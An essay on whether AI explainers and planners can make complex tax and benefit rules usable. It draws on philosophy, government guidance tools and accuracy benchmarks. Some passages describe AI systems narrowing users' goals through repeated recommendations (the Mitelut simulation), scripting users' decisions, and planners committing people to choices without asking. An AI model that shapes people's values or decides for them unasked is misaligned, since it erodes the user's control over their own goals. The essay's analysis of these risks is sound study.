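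People can know a rule and still fail Hills's test. *User-Friendly Taxpaying* (Thomas 2017) describes a woman who replaces damaged windows in her office building. She knows that she can deduct the cost of repairs immediately but not the cost of improvements, but she doesn't know which the new windows are. An explainer that gave only this rule as its reason would tell her nothing new. She needs to know what makes building work a repair or an improvement, so that she can also classify work on the roof if it leaks next year.

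Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, finds Hills's account too narrow. Sliwa holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to acquiring it. Experience seems to give people a similar ability with rules. A parent who has dealt with the benefits office for ten years may predict its decisions well without being able to explain them. That ability is enough for planning, but contesting a decision requires the abilities Hills describes, to follow and give explanations.

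Hills wrote about morality, and not all her worries apply to tax. Most people see nothing wrong with relying on an expert for the amount of a tax bill, but many find it odd to rely on one for a verdict that abortion is wrong. Hills (2013) discusses several possible explanations in *Moral Testimony*, including that people ought to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments. If that is right, it matters most when citizens judge whether rules are good. Whether the childcare limit treats families fairly is a moral question, so a voter who accepted an explainer's verdict on it would be deferring in the way that troubles Hills, even if the verdict were correct.

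The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees that testimony yields at best knowledge, and that knowledge without understanding often falls short of the ideal. But it argues that neither point shows that accepting reliable testimony is bad, or that people who ignored it would understand more. The taxpayer who learns that she owes $3,200 can still find out why, and is better off than if she had neither the figure nor the explanation. This reply is weaker for people who already understand a simple rule, since they would lose that understanding and get only knowledge if a complex rule and an explainer replaced it.

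### Could the explainer's knowledge count as the user's own?

A defender of premise 2 can also deny that knowledge has to be in someone's head to be theirs. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads in it without further thought.

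An explainer on a phone could meet these conditions for someone who used it constantly. If the information in it then counted as the user's own knowledge, premise 2 would be true almost by definition. The navigation case makes this view appealing, since a driver who has used the same device for years might say, with the phone in her hand, that she knows the way across the city.

But Otto wrote the entries himself. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he must have consciously endorsed the information in the past for it to count as his belief. If he must, little of what an explainer can supply will count as its user's belief, because it works out answers such as the family's position at fifteen hours only when someone asks. The taxpayer's $3,200 might count as her own belief once she has read and accepted it, but it is harder to say that she already believed the thousands of other figures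 the program could have produced.

A bolder version of the reply would extend abilities as well as beliefs. We say an accountant can do the sums even if she needs a spreadsheet. The parent and the explainer together can say what happens at six hours or at fifteen, so the pair seems to pass Hills's test even if the parent alone does not. This is a strong answer for planning, but its weakness is that the parent has to start the process. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum and knows that he has trouble remembering addresses. A parent who has never heard of the childcare limit has no such reason to ask the explainer, so the pair may never use its ability.

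The extended-mind argument therefore supports premise 2 only for questions that people know to ask. For other questions, users need to have in their own heads at least a rough picture of which rules exist and what kinds of change trigger them.

### Faithful explanations and easy ones

If people need reasons and a rough picture of the rules, the explainer has to describe the rules to them. Complex rules are hard to describe well, because an accurate description is nearly as hard to follow as the rule itself, and simplifying the description makes it slightly inaccurate.

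*Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) gives examples of how hard the faithful version can be. One former provision of the American tax code, on "collapsible corporations", took dozens of calculations just to find out whether it applied. In 1986 President Reagan read a sentence of the code aloud on the radio to show how unreadable it was. It consisted largely of references to other paragraphs and sections, and a later article pointed out that he had made a mistake reading it.

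Governments mostly give the public a simplified version of the law. Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity", the presentation of complex law as if it were simple. In a later definition, Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, add that the government neither draws attention to the underlying complexity nor reduces it by changing the law. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, they were studying the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) publications, forms and answers to common questions when they noticed that the law described there often differed from the actual tax law. The motive for simplifying is understandable, since few people want to read a statute while rushing to finish a tax return on 15 April, the American filing deadline, which is the situation Osofsky (2016) asks readers to imagine in *Smart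 Takes*.

Automated tools took over the practice. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) covers "Emma", the virtual assistant of the American immigration service; "Aidan" at the Department of Education; and the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks users a series of questions and then tells them, for instance, whether a type of income is taxable. These programs use what the user enters to select prewritten text, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, and do not reason about the law.

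Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that such tools depart from the law in several ways. Emma simplifies technical information, answers questions too narrowly and leaves out discretionary guidance. Some of the Interactive Tax Assistant's answers are consistent with tax law, but others simplify it in the taxpayer's favour, which can lead someone to claim a deduction that the law does not allow.

Cauble (2025) gives an example of how this can happen. An employee considering an MBA asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether the cost is deductible and answers its questions. Employees cannot deduct the expense, but the response treats this deciding fact as an afterthought. Cauble calls this "a recipe for misleading taxpayers". Someone who enrols because of the answer still owes the tax, since relying on the guidance does not change what the law allows.

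Blank and Osofsky point out that simplexity also gives less reliable law to taxpayers without a sophisticated adviser than to those with one. An automated answer may mislead them more than a leaflet would, because it seems personal, arrives immediately and usually comes without caveats.

### The part of the rule that applies to one person

The MBA example also suggests a solution. The employee needed only to be told that employees cannot deduct this expense, which is shorter and more accurate than the tool's simplified account of the tax treatment of education. When a rule has forty conditions, the result for a particular person may depend on only one or two of them. An explainer that knows the person's circumstances can leave out the rest without misstating anything that matters to them. Language models have an advantage over the older tools here because they can write an answer for one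 person's facts instead of choosing from prepared texts.

This works well while a person's circumstances stay the same, but people plan by comparing situations they are not yet in. Suppose the employee is also thinking of leaving to set up a consultancy, and might study before or after the move. "Employees cannot deduct this" is true, but it doesn't tell the employee whether the answer would change if they were self-employed, which is what they most need to know. The family has even more possibilities to compare, because the parents might change their hours, move house, have another child or ask a grandmother to look after the children. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations, each with its own outcome under the rules.

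Software can calculate all 1,024 results, but nobody will read them all. The explainer has to select a few or summarize the pattern, for example by saying that the parent should either keep extra pay to $150 a week or work more than fourteen extra hours. The family can plan with that advice, but it is again a simplification, because it assumes a wage of $20. At $25, the parent reaches $150 in six hours and would have to work more than about eleven and a half to end up better off. The dilemma that disappeared for a single set of facts therefore returns when the person wants to compare many.

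The summary does not have to mislead, however. Blank and Osofsky object to guidance that hides the complexity beneath it. An explainer can state that its advice assumes a wage of $20 and no change in the other parent's income, and offer to recalculate if either changes. The family then knows when to ask again, which they could not learn from the bare instruction to take seven hours. But these conditions make the answer longer, and a hurried reader may skip them all if there are five or six.

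C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) suggests why readers might skip them even when they have time. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a signal that they have thought about a matter enough, and Nguyen argues that they use the feeling of clarity. That feeling usually accompanies understanding but can arise without it. He is mainly concerned with conspiracy theories and bureaucratic statistics, which can make a complicated world seem clear and so discourage further questions.

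An explainer does not have to be manipulative to have this effect. "Ten hours would put you over the limit" sounds so complete that the parent may not wonder what counts as income, and then a holiday payment takes the family over the limit at seven hours. A bare instruction might have left the parent more curious. Nguyen makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often people stop too early. People do have to stop somewhere, since a parent can't investigate every definition in the benefit regulations before answering the employer.

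Hills's account suggests a practical check. After giving its reason, the explainer could ask the parent what would happen if the wage rose to $25. A parent who wrongly says that seven hours would still be fine would learn within a minute, before signing anything, that they had understood the explanation less well than they thought.

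## When the assistant also makes the plan

Once the parent in the earlier example understands the childcare limit, they still have to decide how many hours to work. A planner would take over some or all of that decision. It could compare every pattern of hours, pick one, fill in the forms and write to the employer, and the family might end up with more money than it would have alone. But agency requires both foresight and choices that affect what happens.

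### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky's thought experiment in *Free to Optimize* isolates this second half. A very powerful AI has the goal that a person should make at least $1,000,000. It studies the person's mind and surroundings and forecasts that they will earn $999,750 without its help. It gives them $250, and they earn the rest as forecast.

On one view, the AI helped only slightly, because the person made 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied the other 0.025%. On the rival view, the person's effort did not decide the outcome, because they would have ended up with $1,000,000 in any case. If they had decided to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and handed over the full sum.

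People who take the first view can answer that the AI pays and then leaves, so someone who took the $250 and stopped working would have $250. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine a different choice. The first side holds the gift fixed because the AI has already paid it, while the second lets the gift vary with the choice because the AI set its size by predicting that choice. Yudkowsky links the dispute to Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about whether to treat a reliable predictor's past act as depending on the decision it predicted.

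The puzzle doesn't arise if the AI instead waits until the person has finished earning and then makes up any shortfall. Both sides should then agree that effort makes no difference to the total until earnings pass $1,000,000.

| What the person earns | Total without the AI | Total if the AI makes up any shortfall | Total if the AI gives $1,000,000 unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
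| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

On Yudkowsky's second view, the unconditional gift interferes less than the $250, even though it is 4,000 times as large, because every dollar the person earns still adds a dollar to their total. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to top incomes up to a floor or pay everyone a fixed sum. If a benefit makes up the whole shortfall, people below the floor gain no money by working, however well they understand the rule.

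Yudkowsky then raises a difficulty for the second view. Suppose the AI gives the flat $1,000,000 because it wants the person to end up with exactly $1,999,750 and has predicted that this gift will lead to that total. The person receives the same money as before, but someone who holds the second view has to say that the AI now constrains the person more, because the view depends on how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. Yudkowsky accepts this. He would not mind who cured cancer or how, but he does care whether he gets a million dollars through his own efforts.

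A reader of the essay suggested making the point clearer by asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in effort. On this reading, the AI's private reasoning matters only because it determines what the AI would have done otherwise. A sceptic replied that the future depends on the person's actions anyway, since one choice leads to riches they earned and the other to a fortune and idleness. That is true of the person's life as a whole, so the second view applies only to the outcomes that the AI controls.

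### A planner between the person and the rules

Yudkowsky proposed stable rules so that no superior mind would adjust each person's life case by case. A planner could reintroduce such adjustments even if the law never changed. Suppose the family asks its planner to keep its income at $900 a week. When the parent turns down a shift, the planner makes up the difference by postponing a pension contribution or claiming an allowance early. As long as the planner can keep doing this, the parent's decisions about work don't affect the family's weekly income.

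The family may want this. Someone who sets a thermostat wants the room's temperature not to depend on the weather, and still controls it through the dial. The family chose the $900 target and can change it, whereas the AI with the $250 had a target of its own. So a planner can make some of a person's choices matter less while making their choice of goal matter more.

One reader of *Free to Optimize* compared Yudkowsky's AI to government help. He would much rather have a fixed weekly payment for a fixed number of weeks than an official who decided how much he deserved, or whether the money would encourage him to laze around the house. A planner working for a family has no power to refuse a claim, but it would be making the same kind of judgment as the official if it left a benefit unclaimed because it predicted that the family would try harder without the money.

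The reader who suspected that good enough rules might "effectively require intelligence" also feared that people might find themselves in a world run by an alien mind, friendly to them but for its own reasons. If so, this reader thought, it might be better for the system at least to seem like a person, since human brains are good at reasoning about people. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that only the rules need to be comprehensible, not the process that produced them. Defenders of complex rules cannot use this reply, because they have already given up on rules that people can comprehend unaided. If applying the rules takes more intelligence than the family has, the family depends on whatever supplies that intelligence, and it matters a great deal how much of the decision the supplier also makes.

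### From showing to acting

In the earlier example of the job at $20 an hour, seven extra hours a week leave the family $70 better off, ten leave it $30 better off, and fifteen leave it $80 better off.

An assistant that only shows consequences gives the parent these three figures. The parent decides what matters, such as money or evenings at home, and how to weigh one against the other. The assistant still influences the decision by choosing which options to work out.

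An assistant needs a measure to rank the options by. Working fifteen hours ranks first by total income, but working seven ranks first by income per hour, at $10 against $5.33. The extra eight hours bring in $10 in total. A parent who sees fifteen hours at the top of the list may not notice that the assistant has already decided how to weigh income against time. The parent can still choose any option or ask for a different order.

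When the assistant recommends one option, the parent only says yes or no. A parent who always says yes affects the outcome only through the goals and facts they gave the assistant. They still have one protection, since nothing happens until they answer.

An assistant that acts unless stopped removes that protection. It might tell the parent on Monday that it will accept fifteen hours on Wednesday, and treat silence as agreement. The parent still sets the goal and can object, but only by reading the message, seeing what is wrong with the plan and replying within two days. After Wednesday, they would have to break a promise to the employer. This arrangement is plainly better for some tasks. If a family would lose its childcare subsidy by forgetting the yearly renewal, an assistant that renews it unless told otherwise protects a choice the parents have already made.

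A person's control therefore depends on which decisions the assistant helps with, as well as on the level of help. Someone who asks for a recommendation on every decision and follows it has given up more control than someone whose assistant renews one subsidy without asking.

### Goals set in advance and goals found on the way

A defender of planners can compare them to a good secretary. An executive whose secretary books the flights, declines most invitations and moves meetings around has more control over her working life, because she can spend her time on what she cares about. The arrangements also depend on what she wants. If she decided to travel less, the secretary would book fewer flights. On this view, a planner extends the parent's agency if its plan would have been different had the parent wanted something different.

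The comparison works well when people know what they want, but they often find that out by working through their options. Suppose the parent first tells the planner to bring in as much money as possible, and it accepts fifteen hours, as instructed. If the parent had looked at the figures, they would have seen that the last eight hours were worth $10 and realized that they cared more about evenings with the children than they had thought. Because the planner made the decision, the parent missed this chance to correct the goal.

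A good secretary would ask before committing her employer to eight more hours for $10, and a planner could do the same. The question alone might prompt the parent to change the goal. So the objection is strongest against planners that go straight from a goal to an action. It still applies to planners that ask, because they choose which trade-offs to raise, and a family that hears only about money and time may not think about the parent's chances of promotion.

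### Small nudges in a simulation

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) turn this doubt about goals into a much stronger claim in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Much AI safety research aims to build intent-aligned systems, whose actions people would judge to be consistent with their own goals. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this research treats human intentions as if nothing influenced them, although people's dealings with an AI help to form what they want. It is easier for a very capable system that seeks approval to make people's goals simpler and more predictable than to serve complicated ones. People might not notice, since they can still feel in control after they have lost it. The argument concerns superhuman systems, not present-day chatbots.

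Mitelut and colleagues test part of this idea in toy simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that pay the same on average, and the value the person places on each option drifts at random. Over 10,000 steps, the person keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then add an AI that knows the person's initial values and recommends the option it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation slightly raises the value the person places on that option. Although this nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, the person ends up choosing one option almost all the time.

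Such a small nudge can have such a large effect because the random pushes largely cancel out, while the AI's pushes tend to go the same way. Each one makes the favoured option look better, so the AI is more likely to recommend it again. Keeping the AI fixed on the person's starting values reduced the narrowing but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any option's value preserved more of the variety, a result the researchers themselves call trivial.

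The simulation involves no human subjects, and the researchers built the nudge into it. It shows what would follow if recommendations changed people's values in this way, but gives no evidence that they do. The simulated person also keeps access to the other three options and just stops choosing them. Someone who tries four restaurants and then always goes to the best one has narrowed their choices in the same way without losing any agency. The simulated case is worrying because no option was better to begin with. The simulated person also collects more reward with the AI than without it, so a planner judged by its users' rewards would appear to be doing well.

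Mitelut and colleagues propose making AI systems protect agency as a separate goal. They measure agency by adding up the value of all the goals a person could pursue, where value includes the chance of achieving the goal. Because a large gain on one goal could then hide a loss on another, when a goal's value declines, they multiply it by a penalty factor. As written, the formula fails to penalise the loss of a goal that becomes impossible, because its value is zero and zero times any penalty is still zero. If two goals are each worth 5, and an action raises one to 12 but makes the other impossible, the total rises from 10 to 12. Subtracting the size of the loss would fix this, but someone would still have to decide which goals count.

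Mitelut and colleagues concede that calculating such effects for everyone may be intractable, and suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would do little for the parent, since working fifteen hours instead of seven violates no one's rights. They also suggest that an AI that could predict a person's choices well enough, perhaps with more than 30% accuracy, would pre-empt that person's agency. The $250 case suggests otherwise, because a forecast that the AI does not act on leaves the outcome as dependent on the person as before. The AI in Yudkowsky's story constrains the person because it uses the forecast to cancel the effect of their choices.

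### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have such an effect.

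One AI model filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. On the scale for actions, the most relevant to planners, a user in a mild case asks for input but keeps authority over the decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions, and in a severe case, the user delegates many decisions in different parts of life.

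In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that about 1 conversation in 47 was mild on the action scale, 1 in 113 moderate and 1 in 6,000 severe. The severe rate was about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 3% of conversations on legal and government topics and 1.2% on business and finance, compared with 9.5% on relationships and lifestyle (the paper's text gives about 8% for the last figure). The 3% for legal and government topics includes false beliefs as well as delegated decisions, so it does not show how often people let Claude choose their route through the rules.

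The most common pattern among the more serious action cases was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message or plan that the user apparently adopted unchanged. Most scripts concerned personal relationships, but some were for job applications, finances or legal documents. Users asked what they should do, accepted the answer with a word like "perfect" and came back for the next step. Claude usually obliged users rather than imposing itself, and Anthropic describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. In terms of the four grades, Claude was recommending, since users sent the messages themselves. The study provides little evidence about assistants that act unless stopped.

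Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,500, users seemed to recognise that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could detect regret only if the user expressed it there. The data also come from a single company's assistant, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

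Sharma and colleagues' definition largely agrees with the secretary argument. They say that deference is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill a person no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. By this standard, a planner that made every decision for the family would be harmless if it always followed the family's values. On Yudkowsky's second view, something would still be missing if the family's own choices had stopped affecting the result. So the low rates in the study are reassuring about people acting against their values, but they do not measure the loss in the $250 story.

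The researchers separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, though the cause is uncertain, partly because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, but gave ratings well below average when they had apparently acted against their own values. A developer who asked users to judge a plan only on the day they received it would miss those regrets, and would learn more by asking again after they had seen the results.

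## How accurate the explanations are and how well people use them

A family can safely act on an explainer's forecast only if the forecast is right. Premise 3 is that AI can supply accurate forecasts to everyone. Tax returns are a good test of this because an expert can work out the correct result for each one beforehand.

### Whole tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from Google and Anthropic on 51 invented American tax returns for 2024. The returns were fairly simple, with income from wages, self-employment or investments and a few common credits, and the models received every fact they needed. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in only 32% of its attempts.

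Many of the mistakes were tiny. The IRS requires people with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, which groups incomes into narrow bands, but the models often applied the percentage rates directly. On a taxable income of $26,000, that gave $2,789 instead of $2,792. When the researchers accepted errors of up to $5 a line, Gemini's score rose to 52%. A $3 error wouldn't matter to a parent deciding whether to work more hours, but the models also regularly made mistakes that would matter to a family on low pay, on the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complicated eligibility rules. Conventional tax software, which Bock and colleagues' own company makes, gets all 51 returns right.

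Newer models do much better. *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, consists of 55 invented returns for 2025 that together raise 63 tax issues. Nine models had official guidance and a blank return to fill in, but a simulated taxpayer gave them some of the facts only if they asked specific questions. Of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key field right, in 64.0% of cases, and its Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final outcome right, in 81.8%. The two tests differ too much for these figures to measure progress exactly, and DAPLab's paper is still under review. However, Fable's error rate of about 18% on final outcomes is well below the break-even rate of 38% in the earlier invented example with fines.

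No model got every key field right in more than 64.0% of cases, so in at least 17.8% of cases Fable 5.1 must have reached the right outcome with a key field wrong. This may never matter to a family that only wants to know what it will owe, but if the tax office queries the return, the family will have to defend a wrong figure.

Calculation is no longer the hardest part of tax work for the best models. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) poses 193 research questions, mostly about American corporate tax, and lets models search the web and look up statutes. The top score was 88% on calculations but 71% on questions about disputes, procedure and which rulings apply. Fable 5.1 led overall with 78%, including partial credit, but the AI model that marked the answers judged that it met every requirement on only 49% of questions. Few families will ask about corporate reorganisations, but benefit rules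 also combine complex calculations with doubt about what the law requires.

Scores also vary widely from test to test. The commercial AI firm micro1 graded three slightly older models on tax forms, checking each computation. The best of them, GPT-5.4, passed only 28% of the tasks in three attempts.

### Questions about the law

Figures for AI legal answers have dated quickly. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that look up sources before answering. The tools answered between 17% and 33% of questions wrongly, though their sellers had advertised them as free of invented content. In 2026, sixteen American law professors rated short legal answers without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the models' answers to those of human peers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) recounts both results,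 but its own tests produced less favorable results for the models.

Manrique and colleagues put 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law to 15 models that had no internet access. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. (Human experts also make mistakes on such questions. In *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), six legal professionals averaged about 88% on questions about Chinese law, compared with about 65% for the best of twelve mostly small models.) The models did much worse when the Colombian questions required a written answer. Manrique and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far its facts agreed with an expert's answer, and no model averaged more than 0.451. The written answers are the better guide to how accurate an explainer would be, because people who ask about their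 benefits don't supply four options.

Most answers were partly right, so a score of 0.451 does not mean that 45% of them were fully right. The automatic marking also seems to have been harsh. A legal expert and two students, marking a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, whereas an AI marker had put the figure at 8.8%. Both percentages cover all 15 models, including some weak ones.

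On the short-answer questions, the models unexpectedly did best at medium difficulty. Many of the easiest questions asked for a single exact fact, while the hardest required resolving conflicts between rules or identifying the legal problem in a set of facts. The models averaged 0.51 when distinguishing two legal concepts, but only 0.28 on whether a rule existed and 0.24 on which judge had decided a case.

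Laypeople will rarely need a judge's name, but they may need other exact facts, such as the income at which a family loses its childcare subsidy. An explainer that described the scheme well but got that figure wrong would mislead the family about what it wanted to know. Exact facts are also the easiest to look up, which these models could not do. An explainer connected to the official text should avoid many of the errors on easy questions, though it would still have to reason through the hard ones.

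### Explanations written for laypeople

In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) asked four models to explain 60 articles of Vietnamese criminal, civil and land law in simple terms and give a practical example of each. Five law students rated the explanations for accuracy and recorded the errors, and 253 people without legal training rated them for readability.

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score, 4.71 out of 5. Yet the students found 196 errors in its 120 explanations, including 41 in which it misinterpreted a legal term. Grok-1 scored lower, at 4.39, but made only 89 errors. The scoring may partly explain this, because it gave 40% of the weight to preserving the rule's content and only 10% to the example. An explanation could state the rule correctly, misapply it in the example and lose few marks. But the example may be the most important part for someone making plans, because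 it applies the rule to a situation like their own. Wrong examples and misinterpretations were the most common errors overall, so the models were better at rephrasing the law than at applying it.

GPT-4o's main fault was oversimplification, often reducing a rule with several conditions to a misleading maxim. Blank and Osofsky found the same fault, which they call simplexity, in government guidance. The lay readers still rated all four models between 4.41 and 4.93 out of 5 for readability. These ratings measure how clear the explanations seemed. Le did not test whether the readers could apply the rule to a new case. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well make fewer of these errors.

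### When people have to ask the questions themselves

In most of these tests, experts wrote the questions and chose which facts to include, but families who use an explainer have to do both themselves. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a patient with symptoms of bleeding around the brain. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants talked to one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

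The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. Participants who used those same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the participants who used the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
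|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models therefore performed worse in conversation than alone, and participants failed to use much of what they read. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were right, and those in participants' final answers were right only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

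The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which is closer to what someone wants from an explainer. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and the participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The three models are also old by now, but better medical knowledge alone may do little to close the gap. Llama 3 did best when given the whole scenario, while Command R+, which did worst, was the most likely to mention a relevant condition to a participant.

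The gap could be wider with rules. Participants in the trial had the relevant facts on the page in front of them, and real patients usually notice pain even if they don't know its cause. But a parent may have no reason to suspect that a holiday payment might count as income. A parent who asks, "I can get ten more hours a week at $20, how much tax will I pay?" may get a correct answer about tax and still lose the family's childcare subsidy because they didn't mention it. The rule determines which facts matter, so people who don't know the rule can't be expected to volunteer them. Simple rules also reduce this problem, because they depend on fewer facts. If every child had a free childcare place, the parent would not need to report any income.

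People may say very little when they ask a chatbot for legal help. In a study by students at Stanford Law School (2024), 43 American adults were interviewed and asked to imagine coming home to an eviction notice, then used ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They entered an average of 1.6 prompts each, and one typed just "renters rights". The chatbots often gave incomplete lists of rights or next steps without indicating that anything was missing, so an inexperienced user could assume the list was complete. The study used chatbots from late 2023, but current models would still have to respond to two-word messages.

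A good explainer would ask about income, children and subsidies before answering, as tax software does. In TaxLab the models had to ask for missing facts, and the best ones often succeeded. But DAPLab's simulated taxpayer gave a proper answer to every specific question, whereas a real one may misremember a figure or misunderstand the question. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the models scored better, and the results only weakly matched those with real people. TaxLab's scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do with a real family. An explainer with access to the family's payslips and benefit records would need to ask less, though those records wouldn't show that the parents are thinking of moving house.

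None of these studies compares people who use an explainer under a complex rule with people who apply a simpler rule unaided, which is the comparison that matters most to the argument for explainers. Bean and colleagues' control group comes closest, but its members faced the same difficult scenarios as the other participants.

### Trust that matches reliability

People seem quite willing to act on legal advice from a model. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in total, using advice from a lawyer and a language model on the same British traffic, planning and property cases. In the first, 100 participants rated how willing they would be to act on the advice, and the researchers told half of them where it came from. Participants who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice. A second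 experiment with 78 people produced the same result. In the third, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so the preference cannot simply mean that the texts looked the same.

These participants said what they would do about other people's problems, and nobody had to live with the result. Preferring the model's advice is also not a mistake if the advice is better. One of the cases shows why laypeople may find it hard to judge whether it is. A neighbour who has failed to get planning permission seems about to knock down his house. The lawyer's advice cites the section of planning law that requires permission for development, including demolition. The model's advice cites a different section, which it describes as covering conservation areas, although the case does not mention one. A reader has to know some planning law to see that this might matter.

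People need calibrated trust, which means relying on an adviser only as far as it is reliable. Knowing that an explainer is right 90% of the time helps, but knowing which answers are likely to be wrong helps much more. Suppose a family gets 100 answers over several years, 10 of them wrong, and can afford to have a human adviser check 20. If the family picks 20 at random, it will catch two errors on average and act on the other eight. If an equally accurate explainer flags 20 answers as doubtful, and those include eight of the errors, the family will catch eight and act on only two.

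People who know a rule can do some of this flagging for themselves. A parent who knows that the childcare limit is $150 of extra pay a week will see at once that seven hours at $25 is too much, whatever the explainer says. People who can't learn the rules have to look for other signs of error, and the obvious ones are not very useful:

- **How well the answer seems to fit the question.** Manrique and colleagues rated 11,055 written answers both for how directly they addressed the question and for whether they were correct. The two ratings had almost nothing to do with each other (a correlation of 0.08).
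- **Whether it cites a rule.** Only 53.2% of the numbered legal provisions that the 15 models cited were correct. Another 45.2% pointed to the wrong provision and 1.6% to one that does not exist. Someone who checked only whether a provision existed would catch about one bad citation in 29, and catching the rest would mean reading the provision and understanding it. GPT-5.4 did far better than average, with 90.3% correct.
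- **Whether another model agrees.** When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro managed alone.
- **How things turn out.** A mistake may come to light only months later, or never.

Asking a question again in different words works somewhat better, because it can expose unstable answers. Two participants in the Oxford trial described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Either might have become suspicious after seeing both replies. But this check can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

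People's trust can rise for no good reason when they lack good signs of whether an explanation is accurate. In the Stanford Law School interviews, trust rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after people used a chatbot, although the eviction was fictional and they couldn't find out whether the chatbot's advice would have worked. Some who said they distrusted it still accepted details such as the number of days an ordinance allowed.

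Making rules more complex takes away a check that people already have, and explainers tend to make more errors on harder rules. A defender of explainers can reply that people often trust doctors and mechanics on no better evidence than they would have for trusting an explainer, but an ordinary visit to a mechanic doesn't take away a check that people had before.

### What better models would fix

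Developers can fix several of these failures with methods that already exist. An explainer can pass its calculations to ordinary tax software, which would remove the $3 errors and many larger ones. It can also look up exact facts in current official sources. When GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had access to official guidance, the share of TaxLab returns it completed without a mistake in any key field rose by 7.3 percentage points. Looking up sources also helps with recent legal changes. These caused some of the worst results in the Colombian test, where several questions depended on court decisions made after the models were trained. Better reasoning should also lead to fewer wrong examples.

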